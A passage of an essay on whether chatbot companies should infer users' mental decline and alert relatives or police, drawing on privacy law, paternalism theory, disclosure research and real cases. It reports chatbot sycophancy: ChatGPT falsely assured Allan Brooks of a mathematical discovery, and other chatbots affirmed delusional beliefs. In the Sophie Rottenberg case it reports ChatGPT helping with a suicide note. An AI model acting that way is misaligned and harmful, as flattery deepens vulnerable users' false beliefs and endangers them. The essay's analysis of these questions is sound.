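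If the Act does not apply, neither its ban on disclosure nor the exception to that ban applies. A company would then have more freedom under federal law to contact the police or a relative, though state laws such as Washington's would still apply. Users would also have less protection against other people who want to read their chats.

### Three weeks of mania

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot for three weeks, mostly at four in the morning. She says she no longer needs sleep, plans to start five companies and has begun spending her savings. The system compares these messages with her earlier ones and infers a manic episode. She has not mentioned death or violence.

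| Act | EU, no prior consent | EU, explicit prior consent | Washington, no prior consent | Washington, prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the episode | Probably unlawful | Lawful for the agreed purpose | Lawful only if necessary for the service she requested | Lawful for the agreed purpose |
| Keep a note of it | Probably unlawful | Lawful for as long as the purpose requires | Same test, but harder to meet | Lawful until she withdraws consent or asks for deletion |
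| Tell her sister | Probably unlawful | Lawful if she agreed to this kind of alert | Probably unlawful | Lawful with separate consent to share |
| Tell the police | Probably unlawful | Lawful only if she agreed to it | Probably unlawful | Lawful only if she agreed to it |

In the EU, a company without her consent has a legal problem as soon as it infers that her mental health is declining, because nobody's life is in danger and it has had three weeks to ask her. In Britain, the safeguarding condition might allow it to do more. In Washington, it could argue that a chatbot must recognise signs of illness to answer safely. That argument is plausible for a reply about the sleepless night she has just described, less so for a three-week comparison she never requested, and very weak for contacting her sister.

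The company can still change how its chatbot responds to everyone, for instance by making it question unrealistic business plans. It can also offer monitoring to every user at sign-up, so the offer itself reveals nothing about anyone's health.

If she has consented, the company can follow a plan she made while she was well. But both laws let her withdraw consent at any time, and people in a manic episode often don't believe they are ill. She might switch off the monitoring on the night she starts spending her savings. The company would generally have to respect that, because neither law gives her a clear way to bind herself in advance.

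### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, the British helpline charity, launched Radar, a free app for Twitter users. Once someone signed up, the app searched the public tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "help me" and "tired of being alone". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond. It did not tell the person who wrote the tweet. With only a few thousand subscribers, the app monitored more than a million accounts.

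Samaritans wanted the app to help friends notice messages they might have missed. But critics pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when their target was most vulnerable. Some people with mental health problems said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. Samaritans replied that the tweets were already public and added a way to opt out. It still suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently. The British data protection regulator thought the app had probably not complied with the law.

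Radar's worst fault was alerting people whom the monitored user had not chosen. Trusted Contact avoids this. But a chatbot company has less excuse than Samaritans had for monitoring people without asking them, because its users did not publish their messages.

### What users disclose and expect

People reveal a lot about themselves even when they try to be discreet. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) built 240 artificial users from American health survey data. A language model played each user in a conversation about their problems, instructed to treat personal information as private. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the user, such as age, occupation, severity of depression and use of medication.

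The second model could recover 33% to 41% of a profile, or about seven to nine of the 21 facts. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so a company that stored every first guess would store something false about a quarter of the time. In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model could infer at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health, which is not very surprising because the conversations were about mental health. Exposure was not concentrated in long conversations or among the most distressed users. Real people may be more or less guarded than these users.

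Users often misunderstand how the law protects what they write. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. Thirteen worried employers, insurers or others might obtain their chats, and thirteen never read privacy policies. One participant assumed the ChatGPT document she had agreed to promised confidentiality, as her therapist's forms had.

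Ten of the 21 took steps to protect themselves, usually by leaving out or disguising details. One woman asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own problems through the character. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it makes mental decline harder to detect because a classifier might label her distress as fiction. Companies that want accurate signals therefore have a reason to protect privacy.

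Nine participants wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health automatically, so that they could offer privacy warnings or temporary chats. These participants wanted chatbots to make an inference so that less information would be kept and shared. The sample is small and the interviews date from 2024, so the findings can't show how common this view is. But they suggest that a company shouldn't treat acceptance of inferring, keeping or sharing information as acceptance of the other two.

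### What can happen to a stored flag

A court can order a company to hand over a flag it keeps for safety. American law generally protects what a patient tells a therapist from disclosure in a lawsuit, but it has no established equivalent for what a user tells a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this in 2025, saying the company could have to produce users' conversations. That year, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months. A similar order could prevent a company from deleting a flag after 30 days, even if it had promised to.

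In a custody dispute, for example, one parent's lawyer might demand any record that the other parent had shown signs of mania. Most flags for mania may be false alarms, as in the worked example on accuracy, but a judge could easily mistake one for a diagnosis.

Stored flags can also leak. In 2020 a blackmailer who had obtained records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, emailed patients and threatened to publish their notes unless they paid. A stolen list of flags would immediately identify the most vulnerable users, whereas a thief with ordinary chat logs would have to search them for secrets.

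Advertisers would find the same list valuable. A casino, for example, might pay well to reach people in a manic episode. Under Washington's law, a company needs a signed authorisation to sell health data, and the authorisation expires after a year. The GDPR restricts using data for a new purpose. When OpenAI announced tests of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. But a company has to detect such conversations to keep ads away from them, so its advertising system needs some of the same information as its safety system. The safest design would give the advertising system only an instruction to show no ad, without the reason, and keep no record of that instruction.

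## Autonomy, and how sure a company should be before it acts

A company may wrong a user by telling a relative that the user is unwell, even where the law allows it, but it may also do wrong by keeping quiet. How sure the company needs to be before it acts depends on how much good a response could do, how much harm a mistake would cause, and what the user has agreed to.

### Reasons to act

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He thought people should prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything comparably important. A chatbot company can often help with as little sacrifice, for example by having its chatbot ask a user who has stopped sleeping how they are. But the passerby in Singer's example can see that the child is drowning and knows what would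 help. A company that calls the police about an ambiguous message may be wrong about whether the user is in danger and whether the police would help, and the user would suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

The company may also be the only one who knows. A lone witness to an accident can't reasonably hope, as someone in a crowd can, that another person has called an ambulance. But some users confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to act on what they say. The company's knowledge gives it a strong reason to respond to the user and a weaker reason to tell anyone else.

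A company has a stronger duty to help if its product helped cause the decline, just as someone who dug a ditch and left it unlit should do more for a man who falls in than a passerby should. According to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, flattering replies make users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. If a chatbot has agreed for a month that a user is a prophet, the company can't act as though it had only observed his decline.

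That duty leaves open what the company should do. A bar that has served a man too many drinks owes him water and perhaps a taxi, but it has no right to phone his employer. A chatbot company should likewise start by undoing its own contribution to the problem. Its chatbot should stop affirming the belief, admit that its earlier replies were wrong and help the user find support. The company doesn't first have to prove that it caused the illness, because it should correct a false statement even if the user was already ill.

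### Reasons to hold back

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a "right to be let alone", mainly against intrusive newspapers. An adult may be sad, hold strange religious views or talk to a chatbot for six hours a day without owing anyone an explanation. Even an accurate alert takes away the user's choice of who learns about their illness.

The company also lacks a psychiatrist's skill, and its motives are mixed. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model of general chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible. A company with that aim may be slow to suggest that a lonely user log off. Fear of lawsuits gives it the opposite incentive, to issue alerts that protect the company more than the user.

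The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because it will be good for them. An alert sent to avoid a lawsuit does not meet this definition, so a company can't defend it with arguments for paternalism. A company can test its motive by asking whether it would still send the alert if no court could ever hear about the case.

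Finally, alerts could take away a place where people can speak freely. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, hid her own suicidal thoughts when she was 25. She predicts in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that if ChatGPT starts notifying others, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". She thinks confiding in a chatbot that responds well is better than being entirely alone with such thoughts.

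### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows of the danger. A soft paternalist would let him go once it was clear that he knew and still wanted to cross, even if he wanted to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft position. He thought the criminal law should never ban an adult's voluntary choice just to protect that adult. But Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice may not be fully voluntary if the person is under pressure, mistaken about a fact, too upset to think clearly or reasoning badly. Feinberg required only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he set a higher standard when the possible harm was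 larger or harder to reverse. On this view, a decision to spend every evening with a chatbot needs little scrutiny, because the user can stop next week. A decision to give away one's savings needs more, and a decision to die needs the most.

Soft paternalism is hard to apply to mental decline, which can damage the judgement that the company is supposed to respect. Someone in a manic episode may be fluent, certain and badly wrong. But if a company treats every wish to die, or every belief in a conscious machine, as proof of incompetence, it is practising hard paternalism, because no such choice could ever count as voluntary. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on the choice, such as four nights without sleep or a sudden break with values the user has held for years. Even then, it can't establish from text whether someone is competent, so soft paternalism gives it good grounds to ask the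 user questions but seldom to override the answers.

The problem is simpler when the chatbot caused the mistake. Allan Brooks was acting on ChatGPT's false assurances that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Telling him the truth would not have restricted him, and it would have made his later choices more voluntary.

Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism. He argues that some interferences are tiny while the good at stake for the person can be enormous, and that refusing any exception is a kind of fanaticism. This is persuasive for a crisis banner that users can dismiss but not switch off permanently, but less so for a police visit, which is a large interference with an uncertain benefit. Arneson and Feinberg are also writing mainly about what a state may do. A company has less claim to such power, because its users did not elect it and no court approves its decisions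 in advance.

Another argument for intervention is that people might agree to it in advance. We all know that we could become depressed, so perhaps we would all accept short-term efforts to stop a suicide, find out whether depression is the cause and treat it. People may accept this from a friend or a doctor, but many might not accept it from a software company. A company can find out by asking its users while they are well.

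### Consent given in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song is deadly. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him, even if he begs. A psychiatric patient can give similar instructions in advance through a Ulysses contract, also called a self-binding directive.

A self-binding directive is a type of psychiatric advance directive, a document in which someone states what care they want if a crisis leaves them unable to decide. A patient can usually write an ordinary directive alone, but according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a self-binding one also needs the signature of someone from the treatment team. It can authorise involuntary admission to hospital, and the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for self-binding directives.

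Feinberg thought people could voluntarily limit their own future choices, so his theory leaves room for users to agree in advance to a company's interference. Expecting the user to be grateful later would not be enough. On Feinberg's view, the user's choice at the time counts, and later gratitude does not turn an interference they refused into one they accepted.

Many people who might need such a contract like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 British people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% supported self-binding directives, nearly always because illness distorted their thinking. One supporter who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Another 12% rejected the idea. One of them had very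 controlling relatives, and another felt happy and productive when manic and did not want the mania treated. Fewer than 6% of those invited completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented.

Treatment works best early in an episode, when the patient may still be legally competent to refuse it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that supporters usually want these contracts enforced while the patient is most likely still competent. But most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents seemed to assume that their judgement would clearly have gone by then, and only 12 raised the problem of making sure it had. A clinician who knows the patient can at least examine them, but a chatbot company would have to judge from messages.

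Suppose the woman in the previous section's example of mania has arranged for the company to message her sister, but cancels the arrangement on the third night of an episode. If the company obeys at once, the plan fails when she needs it. If it refuses such requests, it may override a healthy adult who has changed her mind or fallen out with the person she chose.

A delay would be a reasonable compromise. While she is well, she could choose to have any cancellation take effect after a week. She would keep the right to replace her sister with someone else immediately, in case the relationship turns abusive. Legislators might have to change privacy law to allow this. Since no clinician has helped her write the plan, it should also authorise nothing stronger than a message to a person she has chosen.

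Take-up could be low even among people who want such a plan. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports the full survey of 932 people behind Gergel and colleagues' study. In that survey, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so. Evidence on whether plans work is mixed. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* describes an early trial in which joint crisis plans, which patients write with their clinicians, seemed to prevent involuntary admissions, and a larger trial that did not repeat the result. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) had better results in France, reported in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*. Some patients in their study could write a directive with help from a trained person who had been mentally ill themselves. About 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission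 within a year, compared with 40% of the others. A form on a settings page, with nobody to help, might be much less effective.

### Whether limits on confidentiality silence people

The most direct experiment is *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), which randomly assigned 562 Californian high school pupils to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. In each, the doctor either promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions or did not mention it. Either promise raised the share willing to discuss sensitive subjects, including mental health, from 39% to 46.5%. After the complete promise, 72% said they would return to that doctor, compared with 62% after the limited one and 53% after no promise.

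So the exceptions put some teenagers off, but an honest, limited promise still did better than saying nothing. A chatbot company could reasonably conclude that it should explain exactly when it would alert someone. The pupils were only imagining an appointment, though, and most were probably not in distress.

Surveys of people with suicidal thoughts suggest that many hide them because they fear what will happen if they tell someone. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. About 39% had not told the professional about the thoughts, most often because they worried that what they said would not stay confidential. Two-thirds of the whole sample said a guarantee of confidentiality would make them more likely to tell, and 54% said the same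 about being asked, which a chatbot can do without alerting anyone.

*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), mentioned in the section on police reports, surveyed 66 therapy clients. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were lower or they had some control over it. Many believed that even mild suicidal thoughts could put them in hospital. Some of this silence therefore comes from misunderstanding, which a clear public threshold could reduce.

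Embarrassment, as well as concern about confidentiality, can keep people from telling a clinician about suicidal thoughts. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) surveyed two samples of American adults for *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*. In both, more than a third of those who had had suicidal thoughts had kept them from a clinician at some point. Among people who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault, embarrassment was the most common reason, given by just over 70%. Other people have no suicidal thoughts to disclose at the time. NEJM Journal Watch summarises interviews with 26 people who attempted suicide within 60 days of denying suicidal thoughts at an appointment. Some had feared that the clinician would overreact, but others first had the thoughts later, after drinking or taking drugs.

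People may find it easier to disclose suicidal thoughts to a screen than to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them by telephone less than a day later. Some may have felt better by then, since such thoughts come and go. But if privacy explains much of the gap, users could become less honest with a chatbot that alerts other people, which would make its records less useful.

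Users at higher risk also seem less keen on being passed to someone else. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), chatbot users ranked six possible replies to a message about wanting to die. The favourite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Users were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The researchers also scored how strongly each participant preferred resources or a handover rather than continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of higher risk.

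The people most at risk were therefore roughly neutral about a handover, on average. But a company that surveyed its users in general would mostly hear from people who like handovers and are unlikely to need one. The evidence suggests alerts would silence only some users. Nobody seems to have measured how many, because almost all the research concerns doctors and therapists.

### Sophie Rottenberg

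Sophie Rottenberg used a prompt she had found online to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. In early November 2024, she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because it would destroy her family. ChatGPT urged her to contact someone right away. She also told it that she was not being truthful with her human therapist. Her mother, Laura Reiley, asks in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

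The essay also corrects the impression that Rottenberg told nobody. In December, two months before her death, she told her parents that she was suicidal, but described it as a passing crisis and told them not to worry. They apparently did not know how serious her suicidal thoughts were or that she had set a date.

An alert in early November would have reached her parents about a month before she spoke to them herself in December. They were unusually well placed to respond, because her father is a psychologist who studies depression and the family was already helping her find doctors. But a message like Trusted Contact's, which mentions only that self-harm has come up, would have told them little more than she did, and she might have reassured them in the same way. A warning to her therapist that she had named a date would probably have been more useful, because it would have contradicted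 what she was saying in their sessions.

All this assumes that she would have written the same things if she had known about alerts. Reiley suspects that her daughter held back from the therapist because she feared being committed to hospital. She might have feared an alert for the same reason and used ChatGPT only for recipes and job applications, which already made up most of her use. Her parents would then have had no warning from the chatbot. But Reiley believes that without Harry, friends and family would have seen more of her daughter's distress.

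Freedenthal thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for the secrecy, which she considers much older than chatbots. She cites research in which two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before. Both women could be partly right, and one case can't show whether alerts would save more people than they would deter from confiding.

ChatGPT could have done better without alerting anyone. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. It could also have helped her work out how to start that conversation. Instead, it refused twice and then helped her with a final note to her parents, which respect for her autonomy did not require. OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental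 health experts.

### A threshold for acting

A simple rule can help a company decide how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user really is a case, *B* the net good done by acting on a true case, and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. The expected benefit of acting is *pB*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is larger when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

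The weights in this table are only illustrative.

| Response | Good done in a true case (*B*) | Harm of a false alarm (*C*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 100 | 1 | About 1% |
| Message to a trusted contact | 100 | 10 | About 9% |
| Police visit | 100 | 50 | About 33% |

In the section on accuracy, about 12% of the illustrative classifier's flags for suicidal planning or intent were correct. With these weights, that would be enough to justify asking the user a question and just enough to justify messaging a trusted contact, but not enough to justify a police visit. After human review, 55% of the remaining flags were correct, which would be enough to justify all three.

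A company could easily misuse this result by letting *p* and *B* refer to different kinds of case. The 12% and 55% are probabilities that a user has expressed suicidal planning or intent. The probability that such a user will die by suicide that week is only about 1 in 750. If "a case" means a death that week, acting makes sense only when *B* is at least 749 times *C*. A gentle question probably passes even that test because it does so little harm, but a police visit might not, especially since it would prevent only some of the deaths.

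*B* can also be negative. If police visits would leave even suicidal people worse off on average, no degree of certainty that a user is suicidal would justify one.

The table gives every response the same *B* to keep the arithmetic simple, but that would always make the gentlest response best. A question may do less good than a police visit. If the question's *B* were 20, it would be worth asking above a probability of about 5%. The company would also have to compare the visit with asking the question, not just with doing nothing, and the visit would then be the better choice only above about 38%.

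Often the company can ask the user a gentle question before deciding. Suppose 70% of true cases give a worrying answer, compared with 10% of false ones. A worrying answer would then raise the probability of a true case from 12% to about 49%. Asking first suits gradual decline particularly well, because there is usually time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point, so a company should update its estimate as a conversation develops rather than wait for one decisive message.

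### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't treat consent separately, so it would let a company override a user's clear refusal whenever *B* was large enough. A company could add the wrong of overriding someone to *C*, but people disagree about how much to add, and the formula doesn't determine the amount. Consent given in advance is easier to include. If a false alert does less harm to someone who asked for alerts, so that *C* falls from 10 to 2, the threshold for a message falls from 9% to 2%.

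The calculation also leaves out fairness. False alarms fall mainly on certain people, such as horror writers, and a police visit is more dangerous for some users than for others. If *C* were 200 for one group and 50 for everyone else, the thresholds would be 67% and 33%. A single threshold would expose the first group to visits that do more harm than good. But setting thresholds by group would require the company to record things like race or disability, and could leave some people in danger without help.

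The rule also accounts only for flagged users, while alerts affect everyone who hears about them. Suppose 1,000 users would confide a suicide plan to a chatbot that never alerted anyone, and its replies alone would prevent 20 attempts. If alerts would prevent another 100, they would do more good than harm unless more than 83% of these users stopped confiding. But if the replies alone prevented 50 attempts and alerts only 10 more, alerts would do net harm once 17% stopped confiding. These figures are invented, and they assume that users who stop confiding get no help elsewhere. They show that to evaluate alerts, a company needs to know how much the chatbot's replies help on their own, as well as how many people it reached through alerts.

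### Monitoring as a form of screening

Doctors have long had rules for looking for illness in people who have not complained of it. In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten criteria for screening programmes. The first is that the condition should be an important problem. Suicide risk, mania and dementia all meet that criterion, but they meet several of the others less well.

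| Criterion | Suicide risk | Mania | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted treatment | Therapy and safety plans help some people | Effective medication | Drugs slow some cases modestly |
| Recognisable early stage | Often, but some crises develop within hours | Often, such as needing less sleep | Usually, over years |
| Suitable test | Good for plain statements, poor for predicting deaths | Unproven in ordinary chats | Unproven in ordinary chats |
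| Acceptable to the people tested | Divided | Probably, for those who have asked for it | Doubtful, since some people would rather not know |
| Agreed policy on whom to treat | Partly | None for chatbot users | None for chatbot users |

Wilson and Jungner also required facilities for diagnosis and treatment. Some of a chatbot company's users live more than a day's travel from a psychiatrist, and many others would wait months to see one. Flagging these users does them little good unless the chatbot itself can help them. The other criteria cover understanding how the condition develops, keeping costs in proportion and screening continually, which a chatbot company could easily do.

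The case for monitoring is strongest for suicide risk, because users often state it plainly and a delay can be fatal. But in 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk, even though doctors can talk to the patient afterwards.

People who already know they are prone to mania are the best candidates for monitoring. In a British trial published in 1999, the psychologist Alison Perry and colleagues taught patients with bipolar disorder to recognise their own early signs of relapse and seek treatment promptly. It took 65 weeks for a quarter of the trained patients to have a manic relapse, compared with 17 weeks in the comparison group. A chatbot could help such users keep watch if they asked it to, but the trial had only 69 patients and tested self-monitoring, so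 it doesn't support scanning everyone.

The case for acting is weakest for dementia. In 2020, the same American task force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults for cognitive impairment. An early warning can give people time to arrange their finances and say what care they want, but a false one could cause months of fear, and even a correct one may be news the user never wanted.

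The wish not to know about one's health is common enough that some laws protect it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine gives people a right to information about their health, but also requires respect for their wish not to receive it. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, asked the scientists who published his genome to leave out a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. A chatbot that told an unsuspecting user that their memory seemed to be failing would take that choice away.

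A company could instead ask all its users, in general terms, whether they would like to hear about changes in their writing or memory. It should not run the analysis for those who say no, since a hidden result could still leak or influence how the chatbot treats them. The chatbot can help them without the analysis, for example by offering a written reminder to anyone who asks the same question twice, whether they have dementia or are just busy.
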